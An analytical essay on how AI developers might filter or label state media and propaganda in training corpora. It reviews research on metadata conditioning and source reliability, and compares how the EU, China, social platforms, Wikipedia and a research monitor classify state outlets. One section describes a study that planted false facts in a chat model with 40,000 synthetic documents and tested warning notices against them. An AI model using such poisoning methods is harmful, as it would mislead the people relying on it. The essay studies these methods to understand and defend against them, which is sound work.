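| Xinhua's web address | Which subjects and phrases go with this site | It doesn't say who runs the site |
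| "Xinhua, owned by the Chinese state, which controls its editorial line" | Whose account this is, and which other outlets resemble it | Someone has to rate every outlet and keep the ratings up to date |
| "Unreliable" | To treat the whole article with the same suspicion | It covers the number of deputies as well as the boast, and names nobody |

Only the ownership label contains everything the model needs to write "according to the Chinese government". The address may be enough for a famous outlet like Xinhua, because other documents in the corpus explain what it is, but there may be no such documents for a provincial broadcaster in Turkmenistan.

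### Marking good and bad sentences

In conditional training, a model is trained on marked text, and a mark is then chosen for it to write from. Researchers had already used this method to control style before *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text that a developer would not want a model to imitate. A program scored every sentence in the training data for toxicity, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. The model trained on all the sentences but started from the "good" marker when it wrote.

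Training with markers that labelled toxic text reduced the average toxicity of the model's writing to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. Deleting the most toxic documents reduced it less. Markers also worked better than deletion at stopping models from writing out personal information, though deletion worked better at making them follow a style guide for program code. Models that trained normally at first and were given markers only late in training stayed more toxic, so labels seem to work best when used from the beginning. The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text.

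Korbak and colleagues also found that marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents. This is encouraging for pages such as county notices, where only a few sentences match state text. But the experiment measured how the models wrote and didn't test whether they treated any claims in the "bad" text as true.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that scatters a warning tag through training passages that a program has rated unsafe. When the model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the tag likely to appear next, so the prompt doesn't need a marker. A developer could use a "state media" tag in the same way to steer a model away from official prose, whatever language the user writes in. The developer would need to be able to turn the search procedure off, because it would also steer the model away from official prose when a user has asked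 for an accurate account of the official view.

### Web addresses as labels

Every page in Common Crawl has a web address, so the address is the easiest label to obtain. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (January 2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the name of the website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The model received the name as input but wasn't trained to predict it. They trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the labels improved results at every size.

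The researchers mainly wanted to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with web addresses on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without them. The model without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

The addresses can also steer the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with 4chan's address in front of the question and 60.9% with a trivia site's. With Wikipedia's address in front, the model's writing was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's. Steering still worked even though the last stage of training used no labels, so the model had kept the link between an address and its kind of text.

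Invented addresses, such as one that suggested a fact quiz, also worked. The model had evidently learned to respond to words in an address as well as to particular sites. This is a risk with state media, because the operator of a covert network can choose a name that sounds like a fact-checker's. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes preserved the efficiency gains, which led Gao and colleagues to conclude that a label mainly works by grouping documents from the same source. But such codes would be useless for attribution, because a user couldn't identify a source from its code.

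The unlabelled last stage was necessary. A model that saw addresses throughout training did badly without them, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 42.7 to 28.8. But if that last stage includes state media, the model sees it unlabelled just before training ends, when new text may have the most influence. A developer could leave state media out of the last 10% only, so that the model never trains on a known state article without its label. Nobody seems to have tried this combination of labelling and filtering.

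Labels are already used in training larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes starting each training example with a line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The purpose was again faster learning, but a developer already using such a line could add the outlet's owner with little extra work.

### Labels that help and labels that don't

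Later studies found that the benefit depends on the label and on how people use the model. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They compared full web addresses, quality scores from 3 to 5, and labels for topic and format. Only the addresses made training faster, and a model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels.

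That gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without them, the labelled model averaged 46.9 and the unlabelled one 46.7. The researchers also failed to reproduce the result from Gao and colleagues, possibly because they used different data and tests. Adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit.

Topic labels didn't speed up training, but they were good for steering. The researchers computed each possible next word's score twice, with and without a label, and exaggerated the difference:

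score = score without label + *γ* × (score with label − score without label)

If "rejoined" scores 2 without a label and 5 with a Russian state label, setting *γ* to 1.5 raises its score to 6.5. In principle, a developer could also steer the model away from a source by setting *γ* below zero; at −0.5, the score falls to 0.5. A label may therefore help control a model's tone even if it doesn't improve the model's benchmark results.

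A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that labels helped only when they were detailed. Quality scores on a scale from 25 to 50 worked about as well as full web addresses, but the same scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 had no effect. The website's name alone gave about half the benefit of the full address. If this carries over to state media, naming the outlet should teach a model more than a yes-or-no label such as "state media". But these experiments tested general knowledge and reasoning, not attribution, for which a coarse label could still be enough.

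Training with labels can make a model perform worse on short prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages so that they could control exactly what a label revealed. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, produced 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed none, some or all of these choices, and half of the training sentences had no label. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

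| Tokens given | No labels in training | Labels with three choices | Labels with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

A model trained without labels has to infer from the first few words what kind of text it is reading. A model trained with labels can often use the label instead, so training does less to teach it this inference, and it fails when it has only a few words and no label. Given a longer opening, it does as well as the model trained without labels, and may do slightly better.

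By analogy, a model trained with source labels might be worse at recognising which account of Chinese politics it is drawing on when asked a short question such as "Is China a democracy?", and might mix official phrases with a scholar's in the same answer. The harm may be much smaller in practice, because real web text is far more varied than 32 grammars and chatbots usually receive long instructions before the user's question. Still, a developer should test a model trained with labels on short, unlabelled questions, since most people will use it that way.

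*Beyond URLs* also tried putting the label at the end of the document, so that the model had to predict it after reading the text. With detailed topic labels, the model needed about 20% less training data. For state media, an end label would train the model to attribute an article to its likely source after reading it. The experiment didn't test attribution, and putting web addresses at the end barely improved benchmark results.

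### Learning which sources are reliable

The labels discussed so far affected style and general ability. A label would be more useful if it also affected how readily a model accepts a source's claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) presents some evidence that this can happen.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. One consisted of questions and answers about the strings, such as a question about xyz's occupation with the answer "queen". The other consisted of definitions of the strings, each preceded by one of two meaningless tags that were not explained anywhere in the text. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers,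 and those with the second tag never did.

In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings, with no questions to check them against. All the new definitions were correct, whichever tag they had. The model still answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had the first tag, because it had learned to take up more from the source that had been accurate in the first stage.

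The effect was small, but it grew with model size and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. It also depended on word order, and on one test it appeared only when the famous person's name came last. On a more direct test, the model did better with definitions under a tag it had never seen than with those under the second tag or even the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. The claims were one line long and simply true or false, unlike most of what a state newspaper prints.

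If the same mechanism works in pretraining, labels could sometimes make a model trust propaganda more. The model learned how reliable each source was from how well that source agreed with the rest of the training data. Claims invented by a covert network conflict with most other text, so labelling them should make the model less likely to accept them. But Xinhua is usually right about holidays, interest rates and rainfall, and much of the other Chinese text in the corpus repeats the government's phrases. A model could learn that "Source: Xinhua" marks reliable text, and then accept Xinhua's political claims more readily. The risk is greatest in languages where independent reporting is scarce.

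### Documents that begin with a warning

A developer might try to avoid this problem by adding a notice that a document is false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) tested such notices as part of a study of how to plant false facts in models. The aim was to find out whether a model would still take up a fact if it could tell that the documents were fake.

Researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents for each of 24 false facts, such as news articles and textbook pages that treated the fact as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on the mixture. Some of the false facts were absurd, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent, and others were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract in 2022. The researchers counted a model as believing a false fact if its answers were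 consistent with it, including when they asked about the fact indirectly or argued against it.

They then repeated the training with a notice at the top of every document. A short version said the document was synthetic and that someone had added it to the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model could read the notices, because when the researchers showed it such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it pointed to the notice and said no.

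Telling the model to pretend did work in conversations. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations that opened with the false facts, described them as false, and told the model to answer as if they were true. When they removed this opening and asked normal questions, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction was only partly effective at the top of a document. They think that in a conversation the model learns the false answers as part of a role, without changing its ordinary answers.

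These results are a serious problem for warning labels, because the notices failed on plausible claims and most propaganda that a developer would worry about is plausible. The model is trained to predict the words of the document, and that task doesn't require it to reject what they claim. Its training text contains one sentence labelling the claim false, followed by hundreds of words that repeat the claim in detail.

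However, the experiment was unusually favourable to the false claims, because the model read 40,000 consistent documents about a single fact at the end of its training. It also had no chance to learn from experience how reliable the notices were, unlike the model that learned two tags by checking them against questions and answers. Labels applied throughout the corpus from the start of training might work better.

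A source label also has a different aim from a warning that a claim is false. It only has to teach the model who made the claim, which can leave open whether the claim is true, while a warning fails unless the model learns to reject the claim. When the answer to a question depends on a definition, as with whether China is a democracy, there may be no single false sentence to warn about.

*Believe It or Not* also found that a model took up false facts about equally whether its training documents were rewritten to attribute them to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. This suggests that a model trained with source labels might correctly report what the Chinese government says about its political system, but still repeat the same claim as fact when asked about the system directly.

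In their standard method, the researchers put a short, meaningless tag in front of every false document and left ordinary web pages untagged. This made the model much less likely to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations, but it still gave the false answer when asked about the subject. Labelling state media could similarly keep a model from repeating official slogans in unrelated conversations without stopping it from repeating the underlying claims when asked about them.

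### Using a source's name in the prompt

A model that has learned about sources also has to use that knowledge when it answers. To check whether models do this, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, August 2025) gave them documents in the prompt, each with a web address. ("SMeL" stands for synthetic media literacy.) A language model wrote the documents in the style of sites such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Reddit and 4chan. The documents described invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so the tested models could not already know the answers. The models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources.

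The table shows how often five models made errors when the bad source was 4chan. In the first task, the 4chan document was the only one with an answer, and the model should have said that it didn't know. In the second, the 4chan document contradicted *The New York Times*. In the third, the model had to write a summary from both sources, and using the fact from 4chan counted as an error.

| Model | 4chan alone | Contradiction | Summary |
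|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

The models did well when they could compare a bad source with a good one, but most did terribly when they had only the bad source. A chatbot searching in a data void also has only bad sources. All the models could identify the better sources when asked, so ignorance of the sources doesn't explain the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described fan fiction as "not a factual source", but its summary still included a grant programme from the fan fiction.

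Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that pretraining is part of the cause, because models read documents from every kind of source with nothing to tell them apart. They propose training with source labels as a possible remedy, but did not test it. The models they tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the test documents imitated state media, which are harder to judge than 4chan because they look like professional news.

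Labelling an outlet as state-owned could make a model more willing to accept its claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each with an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The agencies were bodies such as a civil registry, which is a good source for a date of birth, so a model may treat "owned by the Chinese government" differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that the word "government" will make a model more cautious. Adding that the government controls the outlet's editorial line would make the label clearer.

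Repetition easily overturned these preferences. When the prompt contained a social media user's version twice and the government's once, all 13 models switched to the user's version, though both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single copy had much less effect, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. Most models even preferred a repeated claim with no source to a sourced claim that appeared only once. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only a little. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79.2% with further training, but tested this on only one small model.

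### Copies without a label

A labelled corpus would still repeat state text without naming its source, because nearly nine in ten of the CulturaX documents that match state text sit outside known government and news sites. Suppose a party slogan appears in 1,000 documents, and a developer puts a state media label on the 122 that come from those known sites. The model then trains on 878 documents that contain the slogan without the label. If it has learned that state text normally has a label, those 878 documents look like the work of independent writers who agree with the government. Partial labelling could therefore make the slogan more credible than no labelling would.

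Labelling every page with its own web address doesn't solve this, because the slogan would appear under the addresses of a biotech company, a fiction site and hundreds of others, as if each site had published it independently. Wrong labels also make correct labels less effective. In the experiment with random tags, the difference between the two sources shrank when the researchers made the tags a less reliable guide to which definitions were accurate.

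Developers can label some copied articles correctly if they save the groups of near-identical articles that deduplication finds. If thirty papers carry the same Xinhua article, the developer can look for Xinhua's site among the group's web addresses and put Xinhua's name on the copy it keeps. The label could also record how many papers carried the article.

Grouping whole articles won't catch a page that contains only a few official sentences. On such a page, the developer could label only the matching passage, with a label that claims no more than the match shows. For example, "This passage matches government-scripted news" is accurate both for a county notice full of stock party phrases and for a critic's long quotation of official news.

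Some copies of state propaganda will still go unlabelled, especially paraphrases and translations. The developer can limit the damage by labelling pages "source unknown" when nobody has checked their origin, and keeping labels such as "independent newspaper" for outlets that someone has checked. The lack of a state label would no longer imply that a text is independent. Most of the web would carry the accurate but uninformative label "source unknown".

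A developer could also combine labels with a method like loss masking. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used such a method on toxic text, and their models became better at recognising it without writing more of it. A developer could add a sentence naming the source after each passage matched to state media, and train the model only on that sentence. The model would learn to attribute the passage without being trained to reproduce it, though an error in the matching would teach it a false attribution.

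It is an open question how many copies of a propaganda article a developer can safely leave unlabelled, but an existing experimental design could help answer it. *MAPLE* (2026) trains 33 models from scratch on news articles, some with the web address, country and continent in front of each article and some without. It then tests the models with and without this information on questions whose answers vary by region. A similar experiment on state media could train models with 12%, 50% or all copies of the same scripted articles labelled, then test each model on Chinese politics with no label in the prompt.

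## Who has decided what counts as propaganda, and how

Filtering and labelling both require someone to decide which outlets a state controls. AI developers have published few such decisions, but researchers, governments, social media companies and Wikipedia's volunteer editors have long made them for their own purposes. Some judge an outlet by who funds it, some by who controls its coverage, and others by whether its reports are true or threaten the state making the judgment.

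### A research group with seven ratings

Li and colleagues took their ratings from State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank. Its researchers give each outlet one of seven ratings based on three questions: who funds it, who runs it, and who decides what it covers. An outlet counts as mainly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least half its annual budget. The government counts as running an outlet if it owns a majority or appoints most of the board on political grounds. Control over coverage has no numerical threshold, and State Media Monitor calls it the hardest of the three to assess.

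| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| State-controlled | The government funds the outlet, runs it and sets its editorial line |
| Captured public | The government uses its power over management to shape coverage |
| Captured private | The owners are private but depend on government money, and the government controls coverage |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | The government pays and manages but doesn't interfere directly in coverage |
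| Independent, state-funded | The government pays but doesn't manage |
| Independent, state-managed | The government manages but isn't the main funder |
| Independent public | Both funding and management are insulated from the government |

*Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) rated 606 outlets and classed 392 as state-controlled, 120 as captured and 94 as independent. Only 19 of the independent outlets had the highest rating.

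State Media Monitor's raters start with laws and annual reports, then use press, academic and NGO reports, and finally interview experts and insiders. They analyse an outlet's content only "in specific contexts", according to its *Methodology* page. A rating therefore describes an institution, and an individual article from a state-controlled agency may still be accurate. The page describes no procedure for an outlet to appeal.

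An outlet's rating can change within a year. In 2024 the monitor rated Japan's public broadcaster NHK as captured and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as independent. In 2025 it reversed both ratings. A developer who filtered out controlled and captured outlets would have deleted NHK and kept Voice of America under the 2024 ratings, and done the opposite under the 2025 ratings, even for articles published a decade earlier.

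The American change followed an executive order of March 2025 that told the agency to shrink to its legal minimum. The government then put large numbers of journalists on leave, withheld grants and installed political allies as managers. These steps silenced much of the agency, but better evidence that the government was controlling what it reported came later. State Media Monitor's profile *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)*, updated in October 2026, cites an NPR report that an executive had urged editors of Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. Four Voice of America journalists have also sued, alleging that managers made the broadcaster publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

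Some critics had doubts about the agency before 2025. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes that the government required the agency's outlets to carry certain editorials, but also that the outlets had editorial systems to protect them from interference.

Under the 2024 ratings, the share of American pages in the English part of WorldStateMedia that count as controlled would fall from 58.3% to zero. The 58.3% also combines outlets that the monitor now treats separately. In its October profile, the monitor applies the rating only to Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting, and says that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, which are separate non-profit companies, need their own assessments. Li and colleagues' outlet table gives all four the same state-controlled label.

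A developer can avoid applying new ratings to old articles by storing the year of each rating and matching it to the article's year, as Li and colleagues plan to do in later work. They also reduced the seven ratings to two, controlled and independent, which groups the BBC with outlets that the government both funds and manages. A label can record which of the seven ratings an outlet received.

The monitor doesn't answer to any government, but critics can question its neutrality. Its founder, Marius Dragomir, spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros set up and several governments regard as a political opponent. In the 2025 changes, the raters downgraded outlets in Spain, Greece and the United States and upgraded Indonesia's two national broadcasters, so the changes don't show a simple preference for Western states. The raters also upgraded three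 Polish outlets after a liberal government replaced a nationalist one. A critic could cite this as evidence of liberal bias, although the new government did change how the outlets were run.

### The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

The EU has a list with legal force. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, banned six Russian broadcasters. The ban, part of the EU's economic sanctions, prohibits anyone from broadcasting "any content" from the listed outlets or helping others to do so. RUSI's *Defending Democracy* reports that the list later grew to 32 outlets. It now includes the news agency RIA Novosti and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the newspaper in which Russia publishes its laws.

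The Council gave two reasons for the first bans: that Russia's leaders controlled the outlets, directly or indirectly, and that the outlets had spread propaganda in support of the invasion. This test is narrower than the monitor's because it also considers what an outlet publishes. But as Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022) point out in *RT France v. Council*, EU law doesn't define propaganda.

RT France challenged the ban within a week, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2022. The judges concluded that the Russian state controlled the channel because the Russian state budget entirely funded its parent company, and because the channel had not shown that any rules protected its editorial independence. They also reviewed individual programmes and concluded that the channel broadcast propaganda. They found that it used nearly the same vocabulary as the Russian government, and that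 occasional guests who disagreed did not make its coverage balanced.

The court also considered milder measures, but accepted that banning only certain content would be practically impossible and that a warning banner would have had limited effect. It was ruling on television in the first months of a war, so its findings are weak evidence about whether labels work in training data.

The General Court ruled that urgency justified banning RT France without first giving it a hearing (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application*, 2022). Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof call the judgment a dangerous precedent. They argue that European human rights law requires an independent regulator or a court to make such decisions, but that here a group of politicians took a channel off the air for nearly five months before any judge ruled on the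 merits. In 2025 the General Court also rejected a challenge by three internet companies (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU CASE T-307/22 / Judgment*).

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the ban more broadly than official guidance did. The European Commission (2023) had advised that the ban covered people engaged in a "commercial or professional activity". Three people in Germany then faced prosecution because a free website had shown RT videos on four occasions. Donations funded the site, and two of the three had received about €60,000. In July 2026 the Court ruled that the ban applies to anyone responsible for making the content available to the public, paid or not. The Commission changed its guidance 15 days later.

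National authorities enforce the ban, with varying results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested access to sanctioned sites in *Holding the line* (2025). *Sanctioned Russian media still accessible in EU* (2025), from Ukrainska Pravda, a Ukrainian newspaper unrelated to the Pravda network, reports that Slovakia blocked none of the sites, while France and Germany did best. RT also copies its content to new addresses. In April 2026 the EU extended the ban to such mirror sites, which Roschier's *EU adopts 20th Russia sanctions package* describes as sites that replicate a listed outlet's content, branding or infrastructure. The EU has therefore moved partway from listing names to testing for copied text, because a list of names misses copies at new addresses, as a developer's list of web addresses would.

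### Whether the ban reaches training data

The law is less clear than Tilde assumed when it treated blocking sanctioned sites as a legal obligation. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines broadcasting as distributing content to an audience by any means. It applies the broadcasting ban to search engines, hosting services and caching services, which store copies of web pages, but doesn't mention AI.

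Training alone is hard to fit into this definition, because a developer who trains a model in private isn't distributing anything to an audience. Publishing a corpus that contains RT articles fits better, because anyone can download them. A chatbot that reproduces an RT article for a user fits best, whether the text came from a search or the model's memory. In DFRLab's test, Llama 3.1 continued an RT article almost word for word, so memorised text could matter legally even if training doesn't. No court appears to have ruled on any of these cases. Maristany de las Casas has asked the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots' answers.

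In the guidance, the Commission also accepts that journalists may use extracts from banned outlets to inform people objectively about what those outlets publish. An AI answer that quotes a sentence from RT, with attribution, to explain the Russian government's position has a similar purpose. But this exception is written for media, and as the German case showed, the Commission's reading of the law doesn't bind the courts.

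### China's rules for training data

China regulates training data directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". Developers must use data from lawful sources and try to make it more accurate, objective and diverse.

TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, requires developers to assess each source before collecting text from it. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". The standard's list of such content starts with calls to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and also includes harm to the country's image. After collection, staff must check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 98% must pass.

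Suppose an exile news site has 1,000 articles and 60 of them call for an end to Communist Party rule. That is 6%, so a developer would have to leave out all 1,000, including reports on floods and house prices. If the site had only 40 such articles, it would pass the first check. The standard separately excludes any information that Chinese law requires to be blocked, which would rule out foreign news sites that China blocks, such as the BBC's.

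The rules can let through text that the Publicity Department scripted and can treat criticism of the department as harmful, which is the opposite of what a propaganda filter would do. Their effect on models is hard to isolate because Chinese developers also have to control what their models say through post-training and output filters. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China are strongly favourable, as one would expect from such a system, but they don't show which part of it is responsible.

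The standard is public, but the lists of banned keywords that developers must keep are not. Users can complain about a service's answers, but the rules give an excluded publisher no way to challenge its exclusion.

The EU has safeguards that China lacks. It names the outlets it bans, gives reasons that a court can review, and leaves its own critics alone. But both use national security to justify restricting media they consider hostile, and other governments can copy the bans without the safeguards. When the EU sanctioned eight more Russian outlets in 2025, Russia blocked 15 European ones in return. According to Ukrinform's *Russia blocks 15 European media outlets in response to EU sanctions*, Russia's foreign ministry accused the outlets of spreading false information but did not name them.

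### Labels on social media

Social media companies have tried labelling on a large scale. In 2018, YouTube began putting a notice under videos from publishers that receive government or public money. The notices described both RT and the American broadcaster PBS as funded by their countries, with slightly different wording, and PBS objected to the comparison.

In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) introduced a label based on editorial control instead of funding. An outlet could appeal by pointing to a law that protected its independence and an outside assessment that the law was being followed. Facebook did not label American outlets at first, because it considered even those run by the US government to be editorially independent. Five years later, State Media Monitor reached the opposite conclusion about Voice of America.

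Twitter also started labelling outlets in 2020, using the term "state-affiliated media" for those whose coverage a state controls through money, political pressure or distribution. Its policy gave the BBC and NPR as examples of publicly financed outlets that did not qualify. This distinction is common, and the Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* also excludes the BBC, along with the Canadian broadcaster CBC.

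In April 2023, about five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter labelled NPR as state-affiliated and removed it from the list of exceptions in its labelling policy. NPR gets about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government. Twitter soon changed the label to "government-funded" and gave the same one to the BBC, which gets most of its money from a licence fee that households pay. After the BBC objected, Twitter changed the BBC's label to "publicly funded". NPR stopped posting. Later that month Twitter dropped all such labels, including those on RT and Xinhua.

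Twitter's definition had classified both broadcasters correctly, so a better definition would not have prevented the mistake. The company had no independent body to stop its owner from ignoring the policy, and the disputed labels changed in response to public protest and conversations with Musk. An AI company that labels its own training corpus could ignore its own policy less visibly, because outlets can't see the labels.

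Research on readers suggests that labels can work if people notice them. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed people an RT video containing election misinformation. A label reduced the video's influence, but only when the label was too prominent to miss. Liang, Zhu and Li (2022) found that people shared posts by Chinese media accounts less after Twitter introduced labels, especially political posts. Twitter also stopped recommending the accounts when it introduced the labels, which could explain some of the drop.

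These studies are hard to apply to training, because a reader sees the label while deciding whether to believe the post, and a model usually doesn't see it. In the most serious case, RT, the platforms also went from labelling to blocking. YouTube blocked it worldwide in March 2022, and Meta banned it in September 2024.

### Wikipedia's decisions on RT and Xinhua

Wikipedia's editors ask whether a source is reliable enough to support a statement in an encyclopedia. State control can count against an outlet, but it doesn't by itself make the outlet unreliable.

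Anyone can start a discussion about a source on Wikipedia. Editors present examples of the source's good and bad reporting, and an experienced editor who did not take part then judges which side had the stronger arguments under Wikipedia's policies. An editor who disagrees with the outcome can ask for a review, or start a new discussion when there is new evidence. The outlet has no special right of appeal, but the whole discussion stays public.

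In 2020 the editors of English Wikipedia "deprecated" RT because it published false or fabricated information. Deprecation is close to a ban. The software warns editors who try to cite RT, but they may still do so in limited cases, such as to show what RT itself said.

The editors couldn't agree on a single rating for Xinhua. They decided that it is generally reliable for ordinary facts and for the Chinese government's official positions, but not for subjects on which the government has a reason to mislead. Editors who use it on those subjects should name Xinhua in the sentence. This comes close to the aim of describing an official position accurately without adopting it. A developer who followed the same rule could accept Xinhua's report of a holiday or an interest rate as fact, but attribute its account of Xinjiang to Xinhua.

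But the decision is hard to automate. A person can usually tell whether the Chinese government has a stake in a story, but a program that labels millions of articles would need a topic classifier, and the government's stake in some topics changes. A new virus in Wuhan, for example, might have looked like a routine health story in the first days of January 2020.

Volunteers also bring their own biases. English Wikipedia's editors live disproportionately in rich Western countries and mostly read English, so they can check RT's English site more easily than a Turkmen newspaper. They also tend to discuss sources that other editors want to cite, so most of the world's provincial state media has no rating.

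### What AI developers disclose

The developers of Olmo and FineWeb publish their corpora, so outsiders can look for state media in them. Tilde has described what it filtered out and why. None of the largest commercial developers appears to have published a list of the state outlets it removes or labels.

Nilsson-Julien asked AI companies about the Demos study, in which chatbots cited a sanctioned Russian organisation. OpenAI pointed to teams that disrupt covert influence operations, and Mistral to its investment in detection. A person familiar with Anthropic said its model was designed to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. None of the replies, as she reports them, mentions training data.

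The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more. Since August 2025, developers who release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data, and those with older models have until August 2027 to do so. Under the Commission's template, a developer that crawls the web must list the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by amount of text. Smaller companies only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains.

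If a developer's crawler collected text from 10 million domains, the list would have a million names. RT's site would almost certainly be among them if the developer had used it. But the list doesn't have to say how much text came from each site, so a reader couldn't calculate the share from state media. If a site is missing, the developer may have filtered it out, it may have blocked the crawler, or it may have been too small to be listed. The summary also doesn't show labels, weights or state text copied to other sites.

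In the template, developers also describe how they removed illegal content, but a general description is enough, so they could mention blocklists without publishing them. The summary is therefore most useful for confirming that a large outlet is in the corpus, and much less useful for checking how the developer treated it.

Maristany de las Casas proposes that AI companies maintain a shared list of state-attributed sources, and either block those sources in chatbots or label them with their ownership. A shared list would be more consistent than separate company lists, and an outlet would have to contest only one decision, but a mistake would spread to every model at once.

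### How the candidates compare

| Who decides | Independence | Consistency across countries | Transparency | Correction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | No government runs it, but a small team decides | One set of ratings for 170 countries | Public criteria and outlet profiles | Regular updates, no published appeal |
| EU | Ministers decide | Aimed at Russia | Public list and legal reasons | Courts, after the ban has begun |
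| China | Government agencies set the rules | Judges all text by China's interests | Public rules, private keyword lists | No route for excluded publishers |
| Social media companies | Owners can overrule the policy | Uneven choice of countries | Short definitions, few reasons | Meta had an appeal; Twitter reacted to protest |
| Wikipedia | No owner or government decides | Depends on what editors discuss | Entire discussion is public | Anyone can reopen a case |

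The research group has the best coverage and Wikipedia has the best procedure, but no court can make either of them reconsider. EU courts can review the Council's decisions, but they gave it wide discretion, and none of the challenges described here removed an outlet from the list.

The candidates also disagree because they measure different things. The table gives the monitor's 2025 ratings and English Wikipedia's ratings as of early 2025.

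| Outlet | The monitor | EU | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT | State-controlled | Banned | Deprecated |
| Xinhua | State-controlled | Allowed | Depends on the subject |
| Al Jazeera | State-controlled | Allowed | Generally reliable |
| BBC | Independent | Allowed | Generally reliable |

The ratings in Al Jazeera's row are consistent, because Qatar's government can control an outlet that reports accurately on most of the world. A developer who wants a label that names the owner needs ratings like the monitor's, while one who wants to remove false stories needs ratings closer to Wikipedia's. Using the monitor's list as a list of unreliable outlets would be a mistake even if every rating on it were correct.

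### Whose politics a list carries

A serious objection to all of these lists is that each reflects the politics of whoever made it. The EU restricts Russian outlets and not American ones, China excludes its critics, and Twitter's labels changed with its owner. Even a careful researcher has to decide how much government pressure amounts to control. A company that applies one of these lists to its corpus passes those judgements on to the model's users in every country, most of whom have never heard of the list. A Qatari or Singaporean reader could reasonably ask why a European think tank should decide that their main news source is different in kind from the BBC.

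The usual reply is that leaving the corpus alone also has political effects, because it favours governments that publish a lot, for free, in many languages. State media doesn't depend on subscriptions, so it has less reason to put up a paywall or block crawlers. In the part of WorldStateMedia that covers languages other than English, Serbia has about 150 pages per thousand people (991,000 pages for 6.6 million people), all from controlled outlets. Germany has about 30 per thousand (2.49 million pages for roughly 84 million people), all from independent outlets. Crawling and filtering may explain part of this gap. India, whose state media is mainly on radio and television, has very few pages or none.

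Doing nothing isn't neutral, as this reply says, but that doesn't justify any particular list. A bad list could distort the corpus more than the volume of publishing does, and one based on China's rules probably would. The objection is strongest against deletion, because a model's users cannot see or dispute a decision to remove text.

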